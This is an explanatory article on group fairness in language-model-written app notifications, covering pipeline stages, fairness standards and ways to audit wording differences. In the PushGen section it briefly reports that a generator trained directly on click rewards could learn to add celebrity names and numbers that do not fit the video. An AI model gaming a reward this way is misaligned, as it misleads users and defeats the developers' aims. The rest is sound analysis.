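# Fairness across user groups in personalised notifications written by language models

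## What is a personalised notification, and what does the language model decide?

A notification is a short message that an app sends to a user's phone or other device without the user requesting it at that moment. Delivery apps send notifications to prompt an order, video apps to bring viewers back, and language-learning apps to remind learners to practise. A notification is personalised when some part of it depends on the recipient, such as the restaurant it mentions, the hour it arrives, or the wording. Companies automated the choice of item and hour years ago. Since about 2023, some have also used large language models, which are programs that produce text from instructions and examples, to write the messages.

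Text that varies from person to person can also vary by user group, a set of people who share an attribute such as gender, age band, region, language, ethnicity or income. For example, a delivery app might send women gentler messages than men, or mention discounts mostly to people in poorer postcodes. A measured difference like this between groups is called a disparity, and it may or may not be unfair. Finding its cause requires knowing which part of the system made each choice. The language model usually makes fewer of these choices than the phrase "AI notification" suggests.

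### One message, step by step

*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of 28 academic and industry sources, divides the process of sending a notification into five stages: selecting the audience, ranking the content, choosing the send time, generating the message and ranking the candidate messages. According to Agrawal, language models are directly relevant only to the last two. These two stages make up the message layer, which sets the wording after the user, the item and often the send time have been chosen.

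Suppose Amina, a customer of a food-delivery app, has not ordered for nine days. The app first has to decide whether to notify her. Typically, a model estimates how likely each person is to respond, and the app excludes anyone below a cut-off. Meta (2022) described such a rule for Instagram's daily digests. As a side effect, a large portion of the digests went to people who were already fairly active on the app.

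The next step is to choose the item. *Beyond the Click* (Sinha, 2024) describes how software does this at DoorDash, an American delivery company. The software collects restaurants within range of a customer's recently used addresses, then ranks them with a model trained on a year of data to predict orders over the next seven days. In this example, the top-ranked restaurant for Amina is Lantern Kitchen, which serves dumplings.

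The system also has to decide when to send a notification. Many systems plan a day's messages in advance or check every user at fixed intervals. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Douyin, a Chinese short-video app, that sets the time of its next check for each user and decides at that check whether to send anything.

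Only now does the writing begin. A generator produces candidate messages about Lantern Kitchen and a ranking model picks one. Frequency limits can still stop or demote it, although many systems apply these limits earlier. Some are plain daily caps. Instagram also penalises repetition, using a formula that Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) sets out:

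Score(c) = R(c) × D(c), where D(c) = (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

R(c) is the candidate's relevance score. Each p equals 1 if the candidate resembles a recently sent notification in one respect, such as its author or product type, and 0 otherwise. Each w is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the penalty. With invented weights of 0.4 for a repeated author and 0.3 for a repeated product type, a score of 0.50 falls to 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the candidate repeats both.

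Finally, the app records what Amina does. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the share of delivered notifications that users open. The system uses this record in later predictions. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* (2024) lists a person's past clicks on notifications, and the number already sent to that person, among the signals behind each new prediction. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*Large Language Models for Social Networks*, 2024) used engagement data from Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, to train the model that scores its machine-written messages. They retrain it periodically because tastes change.

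These stages are not always separate. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model at Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video platform, that uses a user's click history and profile to output a code for the video to recommend. The model can then write the accompanying text. Agrawal's table, which gives language models no role in content ranking, therefore no longer holds at Kuaishou.

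### Templates and generated text

The older way to word a notification is a template with slots:

"Hi {first name}, {restaurant} is open now. Order your {dish}!"

Software fills in the blanks, and Amina reads "Hi Amina, Lantern Kitchen is open now. Order your dumplings!" Every other customer gets the same sentence with different nouns. A language model with the same facts could write any of these:

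- "Long Tuesday? Lantern Kitchen can have dumplings at your door by 7.15."
- "Give yourself a night off from cooking. Lantern Kitchen is open."
- "Dumplings for under £9 tonight at Lantern Kitchen."

All the messages promote the same restaurant at the same hour. But the one about a night off assumes that Amina does the cooking at home, and the one about £9 assumes that price matters most to her. The app could send the cooking message mainly to women and the price message mainly to poorer districts even if no employee had written a rule telling it to, and quite possibly nobody would have read the messages before they went out.

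A system can also vary tone between people without using a language model. Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*. Their employer, the messaging vendor Aampe, built the system, which was tested in an app that offers food delivery among other services. Marketers write the messages and label them by features such as tone of voice, greeting and offer. An algorithm called a contextual bandit learns which options to show each kind of user by trying them and observing responses. It picks a value for each label, and the system sends the message in the catalogue that matches those values most closely.

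Duolingo, the language-learning app, had already used a bandit algorithm to choose among pre-written practice reminders. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, data from about 200 million reminders showed that the best template differed from one language to another. In both systems a reviewer can read everything the app might send, which isn't possible when a model generates the text because there is no complete list of messages.

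### PushGen, a system in use

The fullest public account of model-written notifications also comes from Kuaishou. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that people could write only a few thousand notifications a day, while users uploaded hundreds of millions of videos or more to the platform daily.

PushGen first uses a model that accepts both images and text to turn each video's frames, speech transcript, title and category into a written description. A language model with eight billion parameters then receives this description, a task instruction and a style category such as suspense, emotion or practical, and writes a notification in that style. Running the language model across the style categories produces several candidate notifications for each video.

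The team trained the model to write in these styles using just over 70,000 past notifications, which a larger model had sorted by category. They removed notifications that had performed poorly, including any with a click-through rate of 0.6% or less, and gave more weight in training to those that got more clicks. Past clicks therefore influence how the model writes before any ranking takes place.

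Choosing among the candidates falls to a reward model, a model trained on past responses to predict which candidate message will do better. To train it, the team sent different texts for the same video to small portions of users and recorded which text had the higher click-through rate. PushGen's reward model takes two messages, m₁ and m₂, and outputs one number:

r = the estimated probability that m₁ gets a higher click-through rate than m₂

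Bie and colleagues had also tried predicting each message's click-through rate on its own. That worked badly because clicks depend heavily on the creator's fame, the topic and the quality of the video. Comparing two texts for the same video removes most of the influence of these factors. The version they adopted picked the better text in 73.58% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In use, a new text replaces the existing one only if the reward model rates it higher.

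The team also tried training the generator directly on the reward model's scores, but decided against it. Users readily click on notifications that contain celebrity names and specific numbers, so a generator rewarded for clicks can learn to include them even when they don't fit the video.

In the online test the existing text came from another language model, a much larger one with access to retrieved material, and not from templates. These are the results:

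| Measure | All users | Mid-activity users | Low-activity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, replaced text | +14.08% | not reported | not reported |
| Click-through rate, all notifications for public videos | +4.026% | +3.034% | +2.600% |
| Daily active users | +0.067% | +0.196% | +0.176% |

New text replaced the old in 85.2% of notifications sent. That share probably covers only machine-written notifications, since the gain across the whole pool, which includes human-written ones, is much smaller. The results break users down only by activity level, not by gender, age, region or any other demographic attribute, so a style that performed better on average could have performed worse among older users without anyone noticing.

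PushGen's notifications are also personalised only in who gets which video. The generator receives the video and the style, and the reward model receives two texts. Neither receives any information about the recipient, so two people who get the same video get the same words.

Agrawal's account of PushGen is rather different from the one in the paper by Bie and colleagues. It includes four to eight candidates per message, a ranking that takes account of the individual user, 3.2 times the lexical diversity of templates and an 18% advantage after four weeks, none of which appears in that paper.

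Other entries in the survey fail the same check. Agrawal credits a 1.8% rise in engagement at DoorDash to wording alone, with the recommended restaurant held constant. Sinha, however, reports that the rise followed a new model for recommending restaurants. Agrawal rightly points out that companies credit the text with gains that arose elsewhere in the pipeline, but the DoorDash entry makes the same mistake. The survey also files Duolingo's bandit under send-time optimisation, though the bandit selects the message. It files LinkedIn under tone, though LinkedIn's own paper, *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019), is about how many notifications a member may get in a day. These errors don't undermine the five-stage division, but the survey's figures for individual systems need checking at the source.

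### Where group information gets in

The simplest route is a stated profile field. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed age and gender into a model that selects videos for Kuaishou's notifications, partly because such fields give a reliable signal when there is little behavioural data. If so, the fields presumably matter most for new and infrequent users. LinkedIn's model for daily limits used country, preferred language and job title. Both models act before the text is written. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes a use of demographics closer to the wording, in a later deployment of Aampe's system at a delivery app. The software takes in user demographics and then assembles a message from human-written parts.

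Even without those fields, a system can treat groups differently through proxies, which are signals such as a name, postcode, device or writing style that suggest a person's group. The invented app may hold no record of Amina's gender or background, but a prompt that includes her first name hints at both. Some proxies cannot be removed. A delivery app needs an address, and in many cities an address is a good clue to income and ethnicity.

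The user's history is another source. Many systems look up recent behaviour and add it to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A year of orders can suggest a user's religion, children in the household or a tight budget, and any of these can affect the tone the model chooses. Lin and colleagues train their model to write text using the user's history and profile, which PushGen does not do, although their online test measured the choice of videos and not the wording. When Abboud and colleagues have no data on how a person responds to an option, their system uses the behaviour of similar users instead. Amina could therefore get a playful message because similar users clicked on playful messages.

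Generating a separate notification for each person costs money, so a company may prefer to use one prompt per segment, such as "Write for students on a budget" or "Write for busy mothers". These prompts name the group explicitly, so whatever the model associates with students or mothers also affects the text. The prompts are at least easy to find, because someone has to write them or approve the software that does.

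Clicks are the hardest route to spot, because a reward model can favour one group without any information about groups. Suppose 80% of the users in a test belong to group A and 20% to group B. Group A opens message 1 at a rate of 4% and message 2 at 3%, while group B opens message 1 at 3% and message 2 at 5%. Overall, message 1 scores 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 3% = 3.8%, and message 2 scores 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.4%. A ranker like PushGen's learns to rank message 1 higher, so everyone gets it, including group B, which opens message 2 more often. Those clicks may then train the next version.

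A ranker that also used user features could send each group its preferred message and lift the overall rate to 4.2%. The two groups would then read different messages about the same restaurant. Few people would object if message 2 only mentioned the delivery time, but if it is the one about a night off from cooking and group B is women, the higher click-through rate does not show that the targeting is fair.

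## When is a different message an unfair one?

Suppose the food-delivery app sends women the message "Give yourself a night off from cooking. Lantern Kitchen is open" and sends men "Long Tuesday? Lantern Kitchen can have dumplings at your door by 7.15." Researchers have proposed several standards of fairness, and these notifications meet some but not others.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is that everyone gets the same wording, and the app fails it. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) describes a weaker rule, treatment parity, which bars a system from using a person's group to make its decisions. An app that based each customer's message only on past orders would meet treatment parity but not the same-wording standard.

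Giving everyone the same wording is easy to check and rules out false guesses about people. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers whether the short replies suggested by email and chat apps should change with the names, places or dialect in a message. Some wanted no change because they thought adaptation was unnecessary, too hard for software to do well, or likely to rest on false assumptions. Others wanted the replies to reflect social norms and cultural differences. Suggested replies are about as short as notifications, but users decide whether to send them, whereas users receive notifications without asking for them.

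*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard that applies to one person at a time. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Would Amina still have received the message about cooking if she were a man? The usual check compares a matched pair of messages, generated from prompts that differ in only one group attribute. The app fails if changing "woman" to "man" in Amina's prompt replaces the night off with a delivery time.

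But a prompt contains an order history as well as a gender field. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the standard must choose which counterfactual world to compare with. If Amina were a man, she might have ordered different food on different nights. A matched pair normally keeps the order history the same, so a model that ignores the gender field and guesses gender from the history will pass. Changing the history too could catch such a model, but someone has to decide what a male Amina would have ordered, and that decision may rest on a stereotype.

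Under a standard of equal quality, messages may differ as long as they are equally accurate, clear and useful. The app fails this standard because only the men learn when the food would arrive.

Adapting a message's style can unintentionally damage its content. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested this on chatbot answers, using high-school and PhD identities for the reader. A plain instruction to adapt the style changed readability more, but on two sets of questions it also increased the loss of answer quality that came with mentioning an identity. The loss stayed small when the system started from an answer written without the identity, changed only the presentation and then checked the content. A notification contains fewer facts than a chatbot answer, but its whole purpose may be to give one of them, such as a price or a closing time.

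Equal benefit is about what happens to people after the message arrives. Zafar and colleagues define a group's benefit as the share of its members who get a good outcome, such as a bank loan, and their rule of impact parity requires that share to be the same for every group. The app meets this rule if women and men are equally likely to get a dinner they are glad they ordered, even though its messages are based on the assumption that women do the cooking.

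### Stereotypes and missing offers

Checking that users benefit equally does not reveal the stereotype in the message about cooking, because how an app portrays people is separate from what it offers them. That message would still stereotype women if it came with the same discount as everyone else's. "Half price at Lantern Kitchen tonight" contains no stereotype, but if the app sends it only to men, women pay full price.

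Lucy and colleagues found that some suggested replies assumed a person's gender, as in "Congrats man!" The software suggested nothing for some other messages, such as those containing the spelling "freeeezing" or almost any country name. A filter meant to prevent offensive output probably caused the missing suggestions. A similar filter in a notification system could keep stereotypes out of the text while leaving some groups without messages.

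An auditor needs to compare how the same offer is worded for different groups, and also who gets the offer, which rewriting the text does not change.

### Two framings and a minority

The standards also conflict when there is no stereotype and the offer is the same. Say that framings X and Y advertise the same dumplings at the same price. The majority, 90% of users, opens X at a rate of 5% and Y at 4%. The remaining 10% open X at 3% and Y at 5%. As with groups A and B earlier, an app that must send everyone the same message picks the one with the higher average, here X. These are the click-through rates under that policy and three others:

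| Policy | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 5% | 3% | 4.8% |
| Y for everyone | 4% | 5% | 4.1% |
| X for the majority, Y for the minority | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A lottery that gives each user X one time in three, otherwise Y | 4.33% | 4.33% | 4.33% |

Sending X to everyone satisfies the same-wording standard but leaves the minority with a 3% click-through rate. Choosing by group brings both groups to 5%, but the app then has to know or guess who belongs to which group, and it treats the groups differently. The lottery treats everyone the same and gives both groups the same click-through rate, but that rate is below 5%, so requiring both kinds of equality leaves both groups worse off than choosing by group.

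Zafar and colleagues propose a standard for such cases that rests on preference instead of parity. Write B(g, rule) for the share of group g that gets a good outcome under a given rule. Their condition, preferred treatment, is:

B(g, g's own rule) ≥ B(g, any other group's rule), for every group g

If a click counts as the good outcome, choosing the framing by group meets this condition, because with the other group's framing the majority's click rate would fall from 5% to 4% and the minority's from 5% to 3%. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) adds that no group should do worse than under a generic model without group information. Here the generic choice is X, so choosing by group keeps the majority at 5% and raises the minority from 3% to 5%.

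Personalisation can improve average results while making them worse for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen people for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Adding sex and age group as inputs cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but errors rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The model made medical predictions and wrote no text, but a company that checks only whether personalisation raises its average click-through rate could similarly overlook worse results for some groups.

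Messages can also satisfy preferred treatment and still be unfair. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites a finding that freedom from envy, the idea behind the condition, is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. For example, two groups might each click most on the message that stereotypes them, and neither would envy the other.

The company has little reason to help the minority, because choosing the message by group raises the overall open rate by only 0.2 percentage points compared with sending X to everyone, or two extra opens per thousand notifications.

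### Why a click is not a benefit

So far an open has counted as a good outcome for the user, but it may not be one. Zafar and colleagues separate a group's benefit from the decision maker's utility, such as a bank's profit, and an open mainly adds to the sender's utility. Suppose framing Y is "Last orders at Lantern Kitchen!", sent three hours before the kitchen closes. Members of the minority open it, find that there was no hurry and close the app. The numbers in the table stay the same, but choosing the framing by group now means singling out the minority for a misleading message.

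Some notifications are useful without a click. For example, "Lantern Kitchen is closed tonight" saves a user the trouble of opening the app. If older users tended to read notifications on the lock screen and younger users tended to tap them, click-through rates would understate how useful the notifications are to older users.

For this reason, Suriyakumar and colleagues want the test to use an exact measure of what matters to people, not a surrogate chosen for training. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that the qualities that make a personalised chatbot useful can lead to over-reliance, which companies that profit from attention could exploit. This risk applies at least as much to notifications, since many are meant to bring people back to an app. A delivery company could look at completed orders, refunds and how many people mute its notifications,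 though someone on a tight budget may regret a completed order.

### Real preference or bias?

If many women did like the message about cooking, would the app still be wrong to send it to women? Researchers who study recommendations by language models have debated a similar question. Their evidence comes from lists of films and songs, so it applies more directly to which item a notification promotes than to how the notification is worded.

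*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called FaiRLLM. In the neutral prompt, a fan of a particular director or singer asks for 20 titles. Other prompts add an attribute, such as a gender or a race, and the benchmark measures how much each new list overlaps with the neutral one, from 0 (no shared titles) to 1 (identical sets). For films, the average overlap ranged from 0.459 to 0.545 depending on the gender term and from 0.325 to 0.491 depending on the race term. FaiRLLM uses the width of each range as its measure of unfairness.

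Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that comparing recommendation lists counts genuine preference as bias. In one of their examples, naming the user's gender changes most of the list, which a comparison would flag, but the new list contains as many films that she likes as the old one. In another, the list for a teenage girl stays close to the neutral one, so a comparison would overlook the loss of both films that suited her.

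Ignoring groups can also be a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them give higher scores to models that treat groups alike. One of their own test questions concerns a shop that bans headwear. A model that treats a hijab like a baseball cap gets the answer wrong, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. Similarly, a noon lunch offer during Ramadan can be useless to people who are fasting, even if everyone receives the same wording.

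Deldjoo and Di Noia's criticism is slightly overstated, because FaiRLLM penalises changes in recommendations only when they are larger for one group than another. If the lists for "male" and "female" users differed equally from the neutral list, the score would be perfect, even if men got only war films and women only romances. The benchmark can therefore miss a stereotype as well as penalise a harmless difference.

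The CFaiRLLM measure keeps only the recommended items that also appear in the user's later ratings or plays, then compares the lists. CFaiRLLM tests it on samples of about 150 users each from a film and a music dataset and concludes that recommendations look fairer this way. The figures for men and women don't support that. When the prompts used people's top-rated films, the ordinary overlap with the neutral list was 0.676 for men and 0.613 for women, a gap of 9%. On the new measure, the scores were 0.068 and 0.053, a gap of 22%. The absolute difference shrank only because all the scores did. The relative gap also widened with the other two ways of building the prompts.

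The objection to list comparisons still stands, but it doesn't justify using group labels, which are a poor guide to individuals. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, as 1,000 real respondents might. Adding a profile with age, education, occupation and similar facts improved the average fit for five of the models. But for 80.8% of people, the answers OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave using their profiles were closer to their group's typical answers than their own answers were. The figure was about 50% for answers taken from another member of the group.

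Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that knows only a person's group can hardly do better than guess near the group's average. A prompt such as "Write for busy mothers" gives the model even less information. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, mostly simulated, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%. But its answers then fitted people slightly less well than when it had no information about them, so a richer history is not a complete remedy.

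The minority's open rates of 3% and 5% for the two framings could arise if, of every 100 members, three would open either message, two would open only Y, and 95 would open neither. Choosing by group would then help two people and send the other 98 a message picked because of their ethnicity or age.

### What the user chose and what the system guessed

Suppose Amina sets the app to Bengali and enlarges the text on her phone, and the app then writes shorter messages to fit the screen. The same-wording standard would count this as unfair, which is a good reason not to apply it strictly. Neither supporters of adaptation nor critics of group labels would object, because the change follows a preference Amina expressed and doesn't use a group label. Equal quality still matters, so the Bengali message should include the same price and delivery time as the English one.

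Her choice also applies only to the language of the messages. If the app starts promoting cheaper restaurants to her because Bengali speakers in her city earn less on average, it is using the language setting as a proxy for income.

Suppose Amina has chosen nothing, and the app switches to Bengali or stops sending lunch offers during Ramadan because of her first name. If the guess is right, she doesn't have to search for the settings, which some people would never find. If it is wrong, the app has assigned her a language or a religion, and she may not know why her messages changed. Kirk and colleagues list greater autonomy as one benefit of personalisation, and categorisation without consent as one risk. Which one Amina experiences depends largely on whether she can see the change and undo it.

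Language models do not reliably make this distinction themselves. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent popular chatbots about 120,000 simulated requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. Users who wrote "keep in mind, I am Black" got neighbourhoods with more Black residents. There was a smaller shift when users only mentioned something associated with a racial group, without indicating that they wanted it to matter. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that, among models that take speech as input, those that adapted more to gender when asked also tended to stereotype more when nobody had asked. Users who receive notifications have made no request, so a name in the prompt cannot count as permission to tailor the message to the group it suggests.

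Deleting every identity cue does not produce a neutral result. In tests by Kantharuban and colleagues, advice given without cues was close to what White users received, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that suited them equally well.

A guess can still be a useful reason to ask. The app could send Amina one message, "Would you like notifications in Bengali?", and act on her answer. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) sets out the condition that, in systems where people decide what to report about themselves, anyone who reports nothing still gets the performance of a generic model. Under that condition, Amina would not lose any discounts by saying no or ignoring the question.

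## How are differences in wording measured?

Most studies have the language model write matched pairs of messages instead of comparing notifications from a live system, where the choice of restaurant and sending time also affects the wording. If an auditor compared last month's notifications to check whether the food-delivery app writes more gently to women, any difference could come from the app having promoted different restaurants to women and men at different hours.

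### The matched-pair audit

The auditor begins by fixing everything except the group, including the restaurant, the dish, the price and the instructions. One prompt might be:

"Write a notification for a female customer who has not ordered for nine days. Promote the £8.50 dumplings from Lantern Kitchen, with delivery by 7.15."

The other prompt in the pair has "male" in place of "female".

A single pair is not enough, because a model might treat women and men alike when it promotes dumplings but not when it promotes salads. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, used every combination of two genders, four age bands, five US regions and eleven themes, for a total of 440 prompts. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 each wrote one message of about 50 words per prompt, urging the reader to support either clean energy or fossil fuels. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing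 Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, used 150 requests for a personal message, such as asking a coworker to swap shifts, and 150 for a political argument. Each request had versions for a female and a male recipient, and the answers were meant to be two or three sentences long. Both kinds of text are longer than most notifications, which affects some of the measures below.

An audit of notifications should give the model each user's prompt separately, because a notification system normally writes for one user at a time. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) put questions with no right answer to language models in two ways. They either asked about one group at a time (should the school hire Mary?) or forced a choice between two (Mary or James?). Their parity gap is the rate at which a model favours one group minus the rate for the other,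 so 0 means equal treatment and 1 or −1 means complete preference. On questions about who should get something desirable, Llama 3.1 70B had a parity gap of 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose, and about 0 when the questions came separately. An audit based on forced choices could therefore find differences that no user of a notification system would see. Forced choices would suit a system that decides which of two customers gets the last discount.

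The auditor then generates messages from both prompts, preferably many from each, and has them scored without revealing which group each message was for. If the app uses a ranking model to choose messages, the auditor should also have its choices scored, because the ranker can pick warm messages only for women even when the generator writes equally warm candidates for everyone.

### Counting words

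The simplest measures count words. An odds ratio compares how prominent a word is in two sets of messages. Islam's version is:

OR = [(E_m + 1) / (T_m − E_m + 1)] ÷ [(E_f + 1) / (T_f − E_f + 1)]

E_m and E_f are the number of times the word appears in messages for men and for women. T_m and T_f are the corresponding totals for all words counted. Adding 1 to each count, called smoothing, avoids division by zero when a word never appears in one set. A result above 1 means the word is more typical of messages for men, and a result below 1 means it is more typical of messages for women.

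In Islam's worked example, "driven" appears 25 times among 500 adjectives written for men and 10 times among 600 written for women. The paper's formula gives (26/476) ÷ (11/591), or about 2.93, but the paper reports 2.47.

Most individual words are too rare to compare, so auditors often group them into categories such as agentic language, which stresses competence, control and action, and communal language, which stresses warmth, care and relationships. Islam counted words from lists for these and other categories in a smaller test with 16 messages per model, eight for each gender. With so little text, smoothing has a large effect. If each gender's messages contain 40 listed words in total, and one category appears once in the men's messages and never in the women's, the smoothed odds ratio is (2/40) ÷ (1/41) = 2.05. A single word can therefore make a category look twice as prominent.

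For age, the same formula compares each band with the other three combined. A category that is far more common in one band than in the rest must be less common in at least one other band. However, the paper lists GPT-4o warmth ratios of 1.54, 4.50, 12.12 and 6.27 for the four age bands, all above 1. Smoothing can raise small ratios slightly, but the stated formula cannot produce these numbers. The age ratios are therefore unreliable until someone recalculates them from the messages.

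Islam also used the word embedding association test. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. The test checks, for example, whether the words most typical of messages for men are closer to career words and those most typical of messages for women are closer to family words. This can detect associations that a fixed list would miss, but it still checks words one by one. Neither method would reliably catch "Give yourself a night off from cooking", because the stereotype comes from what the sentence assumes rather than from any one word.

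### Scoring whole messages

A classifier, a model trained to label text, can score a whole message for formality or emotion. The auditor then compares the average scores of the two groups, usually with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean_m − mean_f) / √(s_m²/n_m + s_f²/n_f)

Here s is the standard deviation of a group's scores, which measures how much they vary, and n is the number of messages in the group. With a few dozen messages or more, chance alone produces a t above about 2 or below about −2 only 5% of the time.

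Islam uses the t statistic to measure bias in formality and emotion, which can mislead because t also depends on the number of messages. If the averages and spread stay the same, quadrupling the number of messages doubles t, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. The size of the difference is the gap between the averages, and t indicates only how confident the auditor can be that this gap isn't zero.

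Four age bands need a different test, the analysis of variance (ANOVA):

F = [Σ n_a (mean_a − mean)² / (k − 1)] ÷ [Σ Σ (score − mean_a)² / (N − k)]

The top half measures how far the k group averages lie from the overall average, and the bottom half measures how much the N messages vary within their own groups. A large F indicates that at least two bands differ, but not which ones. Islam then used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of bands and allows for the number of comparisons.

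Classifiers also react to the group words themselves. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FairPair*, changed "white" to "black" in an insulting sentence about a "white man". A standard toxicity classifier then rated the sentence 14% more likely to be toxic and 43% more likely to be an insult. They avoid this problem by giving both texts the same identity before scoring them. They let the model write about John, replace John with Jane in the result, and compare it with what the model wrote about Jane. An auditor of notifications could likewise put the same name in every message, so that only the rest of the text affects the differences in score.

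### The Persuasion Bias Index

Formality and emotion do not show how hard a message pushes. Islam's Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) is meant to measure this by adding three parts:

A = (H − L) / (H + L)

M = (C − U) / (C + U)

I = 0.1 × number of imperatives

PBI = A + M + I

H and L are the numbers of high-agency and low-agency verbs in a message, based on a published list. C is the number of words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", and U is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, one "will", no hedges and two imperatives scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. The gender gap is the difference in average PBI between messages for men and messages for women, and the age gap is the variance of the average PBI across the four age bands.

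In a short text, one word can change the score considerably. The list of hedges includes "can", so "Lantern Kitchen can have dumplings at your door by 7.15" gets the lowest possible certainty score, −1. "Give yourself a night off from cooking" contains no hedge or certainty word, so it gets 0, plus 0.1 for the imperative. Leaving agency verbs aside, the cooking message therefore scores as more forceful on the PBI. Most readers would probably notice only that one message is about delivery and the other is about housework.

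The same thing happens in Islam's data, where phrases such as "together, we can" count as hedging although they are meant to encourage people. Certainty is the part of the index that differs most consistently between messages for men and for women, so part of that difference may only reflect how often the models use "can". In examples highlighted in the paper, the software also mistakes the nouns "waves", "trips" and "storms" for high-agency verbs. It counts "Shall we?" as a mark of certainty.

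Many messages contain no verb from the list. Of the 440 messages from each model, 298 by GPT-4o, 241 by Mistral Large 2.1 and only 70 by Llama 3.3 contained a listed agency verb. The published averages add up only if every message without one got an agency score of 0, the same as a message whose high-agency and low-agency verbs balance. For Llama, that applies to 84% of the messages. Notifications of ten or fifteen words would presumably contain a listed verb even less often.

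Islam compared the PBI with a standard measure of positive and negative sentiment and found correlations no stronger than 0.13, so the PBI does not simply measure sentiment. But nobody asked readers whether messages with a high PBI felt more forceful, which is the more important check for a measure of persuasive pressure.

### Using a language model as the judge

Instead of word lists, researchers can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. Pauli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the two messages in each pair across 19 categories, such as direct, polite, affectionate, agentic and communal. Scores range from −3 (much more in text B) to 3 (much more in text A).

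Judges sometimes favour a text because of its position. Pauli and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the order, and combined the scores:

ε = ½ (ε_a − ε_b)

Suppose the woman's message comes first and the judge gives it +2 for affection. When the order is swapped, the judge gives −1, which still favours the woman's message because it is now text B. The combined score is ½ (2 + 1) = 1.5. If a judge gave +1 to whichever text came first, the combined score would be ½ (1 − 1) = 0, because its preference for the first position would cancel out.

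The average over n pairs gives the difference for category j:

D_j = (1/n) Σ ε_i

A positive D_j means more of that quality in messages for women. The total gap adds up the sizes of these differences, ignoring their direction:

G_T = Σ |D_j|

To test a single category, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve. It ranks the pairs by the size of their difference, ignoring the sign, with the smallest ranked 1. It then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. For differences of 1.5, −0.5, 1 and 2, the positive ranks add up to 9 and the negative ranks to 1. Over many pairs, sums this lopsided would be very unlikely if the recipient's gender had no effect on the scores.

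G_T is convenient for ranking models but hard to interpret. The categories communal, relational, affectionate and liking overlap heavily, so one warm sentence can add to the total four times. The total also depends on how many categories the researchers chose, so totals from studies with different lists are not comparable.

The judge was also told to avoid a score of 0 where possible and to pick one text as slightly stronger if there was any minor difference. Only 6% of the message pairs were scored as having no difference in any category. These instructions don't favour either gender, but they make small differences look more common than they would to a casual reader.

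### Can the judge be trusted?

Pauli and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most studies do, using messages and arguments written by Llama 3.3.

They replaced GPT-4o with a judge from another company, Qwen2.5-72B, and compared the two sets of 19 category averages. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both judges put the categories in the same order, was 0.85 for personal messages and 0.81 for arguments. The judges agreed well on which categories differ most and in which direction. This doesn't show that they agreed on individual messages or on the size of the differences. Two language models could also share stereotypes about what sounds warm.

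The judge might also have been reacting to words such as "bro" or "woman" rather than to tone. When the researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones and ran the judge again, the correlation with the original results was 0.99 for both kinds of text. This was an easy test for personal messages, because only 11% of those for women and 13% of those for men contained gendered words. For arguments the shares were 98% and 73%, so that result is much stronger evidence that the judge was responding to more than gendered words.

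Seven volunteers rated the personal messages and eleven paid workers rated the arguments, with two or three ratings per pair. They answered two simpler questions about which text was warmer and which was more practical or direct, rather than scoring all 19 categories. Overall, their answers leaned the same way as the judge's, but they often disagreed with each other on individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was as low as 0.09. The paper gives the highest value as 20.2, which is impossible and presumably means 0.202.

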